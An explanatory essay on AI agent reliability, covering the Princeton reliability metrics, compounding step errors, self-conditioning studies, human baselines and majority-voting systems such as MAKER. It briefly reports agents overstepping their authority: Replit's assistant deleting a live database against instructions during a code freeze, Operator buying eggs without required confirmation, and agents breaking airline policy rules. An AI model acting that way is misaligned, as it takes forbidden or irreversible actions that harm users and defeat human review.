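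The metric shows that GPT-5.5 still gave mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. The same agent received the same request each time, so a simple lack of ability can't explain those failures.

Differences in settings may also partly explain the newer models' lower consistency on GAIA. The group set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever it could. But many of the newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and don't let users change the temperature. These ran on their makers' default settings, so they may have kept the main source of randomness, which was turned off for the older models.

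### Confidence, rephrasing and broken rules

Calibration has improved a great deal. On τ-bench, the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate was about 67 percentage points for Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5.

An agent can be well calibrated without showing its owner which tasks to check. If it succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no warning of any particular failure. The discrimination metric measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a random success came with higher confidence than a random failure, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents, which gets 80% of tasks right, averages only 0.54 over the two benchmarks, barely better than guessing.

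The robustness results are uneven too. Each score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Twelve of the 15 agents keep at least 95% of their accuracy when tools fail, usually because they can retry or find another way. Rephrasing the tasks lowers accuracy more, with agents' average scores over the two benchmarks ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The accuracy of the agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA falls from 68.5% on the original wording to about 53% on the paraphrases.

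Some of that drop may come from faulty paraphrases rather than from the agent. If a paraphrase turns "three bags in total" into "three checked bags", the correct booking changes, and an agent that follows the new wording will fail the test. Still, the newest models generally do better on rephrased tasks, and GPT-5.5 keeps 91% of its accuracy on GAIA.

Safety shows the clearest progress. The rules for τ-bench require the agent to verify a customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%, a gain of one nine. But Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a rate of 5% for OpenAI's earlier model, so GPT-5.5 did not improve on it. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. GPT-5.5's violations had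 an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

### Would a good enough model be reliable anyway?

Those who argue that reliability needs its own engineering say that raising accuracy is not enough, because two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently until they are nearly perfect. They accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and researchers will write harder benchmarks as agents improve.

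An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency, the score it gets if every task has the same chance of success. We can use this minimum to calculate how close to perfect accuracy is enough to guarantee a given consistency score.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

An agent with 60% accuracy can have almost any level of consistency, but at two nines (99%) almost no inconsistency remains, even if nobody worked on reducing it. The paper's reply therefore holds for the agents in its study but is weaker for easier work, such as the telecom tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly scores 99.3%.

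High accuracy gives less protection on the other dimensions. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time in normal conditions may do badly when a tool changes or a customer words a request strangely, and its one failure in a thousand may be a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

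The study's own data partly support the objection. Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents, so an agent's accuracy predicts its reliability score quite well. But the score rises by only about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy.

Part of this relationship comes from how the group calculates the score. The overall average includes predictability, measured as a Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task gives no indication of which ones it will fail. Its predictability score would be 0.35 if it got 20% of tasks right and 0.83 if it got 80% right, even though its confidence would be no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

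This matters because predictability accounts for most of the measured progress. Averaged over both benchmarks, Haiku's overall reliability is 0.69 and GPT-5.5's is 0.84. Consistency is 0.72 for both models, and robustness rises only from 0.92 to 0.96. Predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.82, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain. Some of that rise reflects a real improvement, since GPT-5.5 is better at distinguishing its successes from its failures, but higher accuracy alone would have produced some of it. The metrics are less independent of accuracy than the group intended. However, a stricter score would probably show even slower progress, which would strengthen the claim that reliability lags behind.

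The study doesn't directly test whether dedicated engineering would help. It compares finished models and doesn't include an experiment in which developers work on consistency and then measure the gain. The dashboard presents the improvements in calibration and safety as evidence that deliberate optimisation works. The paper says only that the improvements suggest this, because the companies don't disclose how they train their models. If calibration improved without anyone targeting it, that would support the opposing view.

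### How much depends on the choice of score

The group fixed its list of metrics before running the experiments so that its expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice, but the choice still involves judgement. Consistency gives equal weight to whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions, and uses similar amounts of time, money and computing. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, the same share as consistency of resource use. An agent that never failed, but scored 0.8 for consistency of both actions and resource use, would have an overall reliability of about 0.96 even if it scored perfectly on everything else.

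The score for actions includes their order. The group finds that agents pick similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. It argues that this makes agents harder to audit and their work harder to undo. That is a fair concern for a bank that has to explain each decision to a regulator. But a customer who gets the right refund has no reason to care whether the agent checked the policy or the booking first, and an agent that can try several approaches may cope better when one of them is blocked. The group acknowledges this and suggests leaving the metric out where variety is useful. A brainstorming tool, for example, is not much use if it gives the same ideas every time.

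The evidence is also narrow. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the group ran each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have their own scaffolds and might score differently. τ-bench also had only 26 tasks, so if one task changes from a mixed result to a unanimous one, outcome consistency rises by about 0.03, equal to the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

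The group also had to repair faults in the scaffold for GAIA. Agents could find the correct answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites. A missing piece of software also made them fail every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet, which would have counted as perfectly consistent behaviour.

### Assisting a person or acting alone

The paper argues that agents don't all need the same reliability. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, in which the agent's output is the final action. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but if an agent issues refunds overnight, the customer gets whatever it decides. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. In the paper's view, this is why coding assistants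 became popular before they were very reliable.

The user who reviews an agent's work supplies some of the nines. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the user corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, together they get 99% of tasks right. But the user has to read everything to do this, which uses up part of the time the agent saved.

With good discrimination, an agent could handle the tasks it is most confident about and pass the rest to a person. Waymo's cars do this when they stop and request remote help. For the agent with a discrimination score of 0.54, choosing tasks this way would work little better than choosing them at random. Improving that score could therefore save a company a lot of checking, even if accuracy stayed the same.

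An assistant can become automation without its user intending it. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant from Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that the assistant's instructions had forbidden this. The assistant was working for a person, but it could change live data directly, so the deletion took effect before anyone could review it.

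The paper also mentions that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without the required confirmation from its user. Both agents overstepped their authority, but the egg purchase did far less harm than the loss of the database.

The Replit case is a good argument for engineering that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A model that followed instructions more reliably would have made the deletion less likely, but denying the agent write access to the live database would have prevented it even if the model ignored instructions. A recent backup would have limited the damage. Aviation engineers similarly assume that parts will fail and work to keep the consequences small.

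The Princeton group also suggests that companies borrow certification from aviation. An agent would have to meet minimum standards for consistency and safety before it was used outside the test environment, no matter how accurate it was.

Such a standard can become harder to meet even if new models behave no worse than earlier ones. A new model might exceed its authority more often, or about as often but with a greater ability to do damage. In the first case, its developer would mainly need to change how the model behaves, while in the second, the developer could also limit what the model can access.

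## The argument that better models bring reliability with them

Much of the engineering that the Princeton group calls for would be unnecessary if models made fewer mistakes. On this view, reliability is a by-product of general progress, because the research that lets a model solve harder problems also reduces its mistakes on easy ones. Patel's point that language models now come with common sense supports this view. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the fullest technical argument for it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that small gains in accuracy per step let a model finish much longer tasks, so further spending on larger models and longer reasoning may be worthwhile even when ordinary tests show progress slowing. They don't claim that better models are all that reliability requires, and they try some remedies of their own.

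The second part of the view is that people fail too, so an agent may only need to do better than the person it would replace.

### What a small gain per step buys

To find how many steps n an agent with success rate p per step can complete at an overall success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is very nearly −(1 − p), the negative of the failure rate per step. The number of steps is then about ln(1/s) divided by the failure rate. An extra nine per step divides the failure rate by ten, so tasks can be about ten times longer for any target overall success rate.

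| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 80% overall | Steps at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to explain how progress can look slow when it isn't. Suppose the length of task that a model can complete half the time doubles every year, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Its success rate per step must then rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Someone who tested only single steps would see yearly gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 points and might conclude that further spending was being wasted.

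This is consistent with Karpathy's account, which was about how much work a nine takes. If each nine takes the same amount of work, then by the formula, each time that work is done, the tasks a model can complete become ten times longer. The two accounts can even describe the same rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimated in 2025 that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If lower failure rates per step caused all of that growth, the failure rate halved every seven months, which comes to one nine in about 23 months. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla works out to 20 to 30 months per nine. The match is probably a coincidence, and METR's trend has sped up since, but task length can grow exponentially even while nines are gained slowly.

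So the compounding argument works only if ordinary progress produces the nines without anyone working on them specifically.

### A long task with nothing to work out

To test this, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Any mistake is therefore one of execution, meaning that the model had the instructions and information it needed but carried out a step wrongly.

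The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first total right almost every time. Yet the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs. Larger models did go considerably longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even though their greater knowledge was of no use in the task.

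Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them. They made errors when they had to carry a total forward, and these errors became more frequent as the run went on.

The decline might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, the largest models they tried, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because a language model learns to continue whatever text it sees, including a pattern of wrong sums.

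This counts against the view that size alone brings reliability. But reasoning before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching right answers, may have weakened its tendency to continue the preceding text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may handle each turn independently.

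Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The team measured how many words each model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models could add no more than about six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per word, or four nines, and Gemini's to 99.8%. The researchers generated the examples themselves, so the models can't have memorised the answers. If the argument is right, we would expect results like GPT-5's, where a general-purpose model reaches four nines on an unfamiliar task.

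The task is still simple enough for a spreadsheet to do perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, since a real agent chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a bad one. They also reviewed records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

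### Whether reasoning really removes the effect

Later work is less encouraging. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at problems from eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the models' new attempts contained errors with a similar structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the effect. The results may differ from those on the dictionary task because a wrong total gives a model only a number to copy, while a failed solution gives it a whole line of argument.

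*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also finds that reasoning models, though far more accurate than other models, are more likely to get part of an answer wrong when more of the earlier parts are wrong. This evidence is weaker, because a difficult exercise would produce errors both early and late even if the early errors didn't cause the later ones. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the history.

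A single error can also do lasting damage in a model that would never have made it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning switched off, number each record in a long ledger. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to one of its past answers, the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs. When he supplied the correct count from outside the model, in front of every message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

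Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, report a more hopeful result that also depended on the surrounding software. They had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each depending on the last, so one wrong digit would ruin the answer. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%, compared with the 14% that the formula gives for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. But another 71 runs with that provider, some of them aborted during development, never produced an answer, and counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. Success depended on the provider's software passing the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. Without that, the same model usually went wrong within the first two dozen calls.

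Agents may be able to complete longer tasks than the formula predicts, because it treats every error as final. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that agents which had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later ones. If agents recovered from that share of all their errors, the effective failure rate per step would fall by more than half, and tasks could be about 2.3 times longer with the same chance of success.

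Developers can also train away at least part of the weakness. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong material in a conversation leads models to fail problems they can otherwise solve, and that including artificial errors in reinforcement learning makes them considerably more robust. Both sides could cite this result. Somebody had to identify the fault and design training for it, as the Princeton group recommends, but the fix is part of the model, so customers see only that the new version is better. If every such fix counts as general progress, better models bring reliability by definition, so the claim is informative only if it refers to progress not aimed at reliability.

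*LEAD* (2026) goes further, arguing that scale improves individual steps but doesn't stop errors from compounding, so long tasks have to be split up. This is mathematically right, because any failure rate above zero makes failure nearly certain on a long enough task. But if an airline's longest job has 50 steps, an agent with four nines of reliability per step (99.99%) would complete it 99.5% of the time without splitting.

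### People as the standard

An employer choosing between a person and an agent has no reason to demand perfection from only one of them. METR hired skilled people to attempt its tasks, and many of them failed, so its data allow a rough comparison. The curves METR fitted to the results show people succeeding half the time on tasks 98 minutes long, and GPT-5 doing so on tasks 137 minutes long.

By the same curves, GPT-5 succeeds more often than the hired people on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. On a one-hour task, it has about a 66% chance of success, compared with 56% for the people. On a 16-hour task, the people are ahead, with 22% against 16%. The task length at which the curves cross can serve as another kind of time horizon, marking where a model stops being more reliable than a person instead of where its success rate drops below 50%. Up to late 2025, this horizon doubled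 every 1.9 months, compared with about seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The crossing point then stopped being a usable number. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it is 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Neither the model nor a person would have any real chance of finishing a task that long. The figure only means that the model's success rate fell about as slowly as people's as tasks got longer, so the two curves had become almost parallel.

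When curves are that close to parallel, a modest change in one moves the crossing point a long way. If better-motivated people had completed half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fall from 440 minutes to 39.4, slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. How hard METR's recruits tried therefore affects whether a leading model had overtaken people on tasks of every length or only on those that take up to about half an hour.

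METR puts little weight on the failures of the people who attempted its tasks, because it didn't give them strong incentives to succeed. A person who fails may lack the right expertise, or may have decided that the pay didn't justify more debugging. Neither kind of failure shows how dependable a competent employee is. METR also bases a task's length only on the people who completed it, but counts everyone who gave up against human reliability. The fitted curve gives people only about a 93% chance of completing a one-minute task, and most of us would expect better from someone doing a routine one-minute task in their own job. A fairer baseline would use experts working in their own field, with instructions to keep checking their work until they were confident in it.

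Human reliability can be a high standard. Human drivers average more than 100,000 miles between injury crashes, which is more than five nines of reliability per mile. In an office, a second employee often approves a payment before it is sent, so an agent that works alone has to be as reliable as the two employees together. Comparing AI systems with people is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but how far it lowers the number of nines required depends on the job.

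### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The view would be weakened if newer models solved more hard tasks but failed just as often on easy ones. An agent's owner would then have to supervise it as closely as before, even though it could do more.

The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the best evidence on whether better models are more reliable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and added cybersecurity results from an overlapping set of models. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, and separately measured how often the model solved those tasks. Newer models solved the tasks within their reach more often on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was a set of medical conversations.

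In mathematics and cybersecurity, the gains were significantly larger on harder tasks. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because percentage points are again a poor guide. A model that goes from 60% to 80% on hard tasks has halved its failures, and so has one that goes from 98% to 99% on easy tasks, but a handful of runs per task can detect only the first improvement.

The study's standard for success is also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run and needed only one to be correct, while an agent that issues refunds can't retry that many times. In half of the main runs, and in all the cybersecurity ones, the model was told whether it had got the task right. When the team counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

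Tests that require success every time are stricter. *ClawTrack* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 229 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks at least once (pass@3), at 76.4%, but the newer Opus 4.8 beat it on tasks solved all three times (pass^3), with 51.1%. The newer model was more dependable, but this is only one pair of models, and Opus 4.8 still failed at least once on nearly half of the tasks.

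More reasoning helps some models succeed consistently but does little for others. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the amount of reasoning from low to high on a set of office-style tasks and measured pass^3, the share of tasks an agent solves in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 rose by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's rose by at most 3.7. In a separate test that made the agents' tools fail at random, the share of tasks solved at least once stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points.

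These results conflict less than they first appear to with the Princeton group's finding that reliability has improved slowly. When a new model passes four times in five on a task that its predecessor always failed, the Princeton consistency score falls, while the Security Institute would count the task as newly within reach. The institute's measure suits an owner who gives an agent only the work it can do. But the Princeton score also reflects a real problem, since the owner of the newer model now has a task that goes wrong one time in five.

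Neither measure provides much information about very easy work, where an owner would expect several nines. In METR's fitted curves, Claude Opus 4.5 completes much longer tasks than GPT-5 at a 50% success rate, but its success rate on the shortest tasks is slightly lower. So a model can gain a longer horizon without failing less on short tasks, which shouldn't happen if fewer errors per step were the only source of progress.

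"Easy" is also ambiguous, because tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, changed well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. Reasoning models that could solve the originals often failed the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they were remembering the original puzzle. The models it tested are now old, but newer ones also fail at tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting faces inside a boundary or loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds of problem.

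A model that scores zero on a kind of problem lacks the ability to solve it, so running it again won't help, though a later model may well have that ability. Until then, an agent can outperform people on average and still fail at something that any of them would get right, and its owner can't predict where this will happen from what people find easy.

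## The argument that unreliable models can make reliable systems

An engineer who can't make a part more reliable can sometimes combine several copies of it into a system that rarely fails. John von Neumann worked out the theory in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), when computers still ran on vacuum tubes that often burned out. He imagined a machine in which every part has a small, fixed chance of giving a wrong output. The designer uses three copies of each part and sends their outputs to another part, which returns the majority output. That part can fail too, so copying never removes every error. But von Neumann showed that such a machine can stop its errors from building up if each part fails less than one time in six.

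Some researchers want to build agents the same way, so that the structure of the system makes it more reliable than the model. They have one advantage over von Neumann, because an ordinary program can count the votes and almost never miscounts. But his proof assumes that the parts fail independently, and language models often don't.

### Majority voting

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 5% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The simplest scheme is to run it five times and take the commonest answer. If the wrong answers all happen to agree, which is the worst case, the vote goes wrong when at least three of the five are wrong. The chance of that is

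10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. The three terms cover exactly three, four and five wrong answers, and the 10 is the number of ways to pick which three are wrong. Five runs have turned 1.3 nines into 2.9.

Each additional pair of votes cuts the error rate to about a sixth, so another nine takes two or three more runs. By contrast, Karpathy's team at Tesla needed years of work for each nine.

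Voting requires answers that can be compared, which is easy for numbers and hard for differently worded emails. The vote also has to come before the action, because five agents can each propose a refund but only one should issue it. And the model has to be right more often than not. If it gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority vote of five answers will be wrong 68% of the time.

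### A million steps without an error

The most striking result for this approach comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by a team from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. Their system, MAKER, solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another by way of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), MAKER's puzzle had 20 disks and so required 1,048,575 moves, while leading reasoning models working alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

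MAKER gives every move to a separate agent. The agent receives only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it replies with the next move and the resulting position. Its input does not grow as the number of moves increases. A model that handles the whole puzzle has to work with an ever longer record of its own moves, including its mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy decline under those conditions.

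The team tested several models on a sample of single moves to find the cheapest that was accurate enough. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its error rate was roughly one in a thousand and didn't rise as the team added disks. Over a million moves, that would still mean about a thousand errors, any one of which would ruin the solution.

To catch them, MAKER keeps sampling answers for a move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer in the race, the right answer wins with probability

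1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

This formula comes from the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one runs out of money. The chance of completing all s moves correctly is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power s. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle and gives the smallest lead that makes a perfect solution at least 95% likely.

| Success per vote | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
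|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 95% | 6 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |

The team accepted an answer for a move once it led by three votes. This costs less than taking a fixed number of votes on every move because extra votes are needed only where the answers disagree.

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln(s). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a task ten times as long needs a lead only half a vote larger on average. The extra votes can run in parallel, so they add little to the waiting time.

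The low cost depends on splitting the task as finely as possible. If each agent made 1,000 moves instead of one, two agents' answers would count as the same vote only if all 1,000 moves matched. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time would get all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts. By the paper's formula, solving the puzzle would then cost more than ten thousand times as much.

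MAKER's last component discards suspect replies before they count as votes, namely those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Long replies were a sign of confusion, and error rates rose to around 10% for replies of more than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model wrote that it could move a disk with another disk on top of it, then wrote that the strategy no longer made sense, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

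Long or badly formatted replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such moves at most. There were many more when the team allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each further round. But move 10,241 took 18 votes. The model repeatedly read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of the pile. If each vote had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a move would almost never need that many votes, even in a run of a million moves. The team found no reason why this position was so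 much harder. The right answer was still the most common, so it won, and its lead grew when the team drew more samples. If the model had misread the list more often than not, further voting would have confirmed the mistake, and the million-step run would have failed about 1% of the way through.

The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Every step has one right answer in a fixed format, and a short program could produce it. The researchers accept this and say they were studying whether a system of language models can execute a very large number of steps, not looking for a good way to solve the puzzle. They also supplied the strategy, a simple rule for each move: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. Cognizant describes MAKER as executing a known plan.

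Most office work doesn't come with such a plan. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had agents devise the steps as well, by repeatedly splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems and voting on how to split it. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. This is promising, but multiplication has one right answer. Nobody knows how many jobs can be divided into steps that a model usually gets right, and the researchers say this will decide how widely the method applies.

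### Which of the Six Sigma Agent's figures are measurements

*The Six Sigma Agent*, from the company Lyzr, applies voting to business tasks. Its name comes from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. A planning module splits a job, such as checking an invoice, into small actions. Five agents built on cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attempt each action, and software groups answers with similar meanings. If no group has a clear enough majority, the system adds votes, up to 13. A language model then picks the best answer from the winning group.

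The paper reports 3.4 defects per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single run of GPT-4o mini, a 14,700-fold improvement. It presents these numbers as results from three business uses: processing financial documents, routing customer support tickets and analysing contracts. But an appendix explains that the defect rates come from putting a 5% error rate into the majority-vote formula. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks the system ran, so readers can't tell whether there were enough to observe an error rate that low.

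All three figures also differ from what the formula gives, though the first only slightly.

| Votes | Defects per million in the paper | Defects per million by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The 13-vote formula also does not describe the system, which takes 13 votes only when the early ones are split. If the system stops whenever at least four of the first five votes agree, then in the worst case that the formula assumes, it accepts a wrong answer after five votes about 30 times per million. These errors alone occur at nine times the headline rate. The paper's stated threshold of 60% is looser still, since a 3–2 split would pass it.

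Correlation between errors makes a much larger difference. The paper gives a formula for it, in which all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and fail independently otherwise:

error rate ≤ ρp + (1 − ρ) × (independent error rate)

The paper reports a correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 after increasing the randomness of the answers, and about 0.08 between models from different companies. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the error rate cannot fall below 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, however many votes the system takes. The paper says the design can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but this figure appears to come from an algebra error. According to the formula, staying under 3.4 defects per million with 13 votes requires a correlation below about 0.00005.

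The share of contested votes, which looks more like a measurement, was about 11% overall, ranging from 8% for financial documents to 14% for contracts. If every agent had an independent 5% error rate, a 3–2 split or worse would occur on only about 2% of actions. Some of the gap may come from tasks with no single right answer, such as whether a security problem is "high" or "critical", but it still suggests that the assumptions behind the headline figure don't describe these tasks well.

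The design has two further weak points. Matching answers by similarity of meaning is reasonable for "$5M" and "$5,000,000", but it could also group two invoice totals that differ by one digit. The language model that makes the final choice can also choose wrongly. More votes don't make this error rarer, and von Neumann's design had the same problem with its last component.

### When the same inputs always fail

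A systematic failure is an error that recurs whenever the model gets the same input. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of inputs and gets each of the others wrong 4% of the time, at random. Its overall error rate is about 5%, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't distinguish it from a model with the same error rate whose errors are all random. But a majority vote over repeated runs would correct most of the random errors and none of the systematic ones.

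| Votes | Error rate if all errors are random | Error rate if 1% of inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.96% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.46% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.001% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.00002% |

No number of votes can bring the second model's error rate below 1%. On a task with 100 steps, five votes per step would give the first model an 89% chance of finishing correctly and the second a 34% chance.

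Using different models for the votes should help, because they may fail on different inputs. Software engineers had the same hope in the 1970s and 1980s. They proposed having several teams write the same program separately and running all the versions together, so that a majority could outvote a version with a bug.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the bugs would be independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All worked from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independence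 would predict, and eight failed together on two cases. Capable programmers made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

Diversity is still useful. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time. But an engineer who multiplied the failure rates to calculate the reliability of a three-program system would have greatly overestimated it.

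There is more reason to expect the same mistakes from language models than from those students, because developers train the models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

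Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. According to the study's regression, if two models from different companies were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would choose the same wrong answer on HELM about 74% of the time when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between them.

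These rates probably overstate the problem for agents. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, while a wrong total on an invoice could be almost any number. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and this happens most often with the most accurate models. Even so, if models become more alike as they improve, a vote between them removes a smaller share of the remaining errors.

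### Where the remaining failures are

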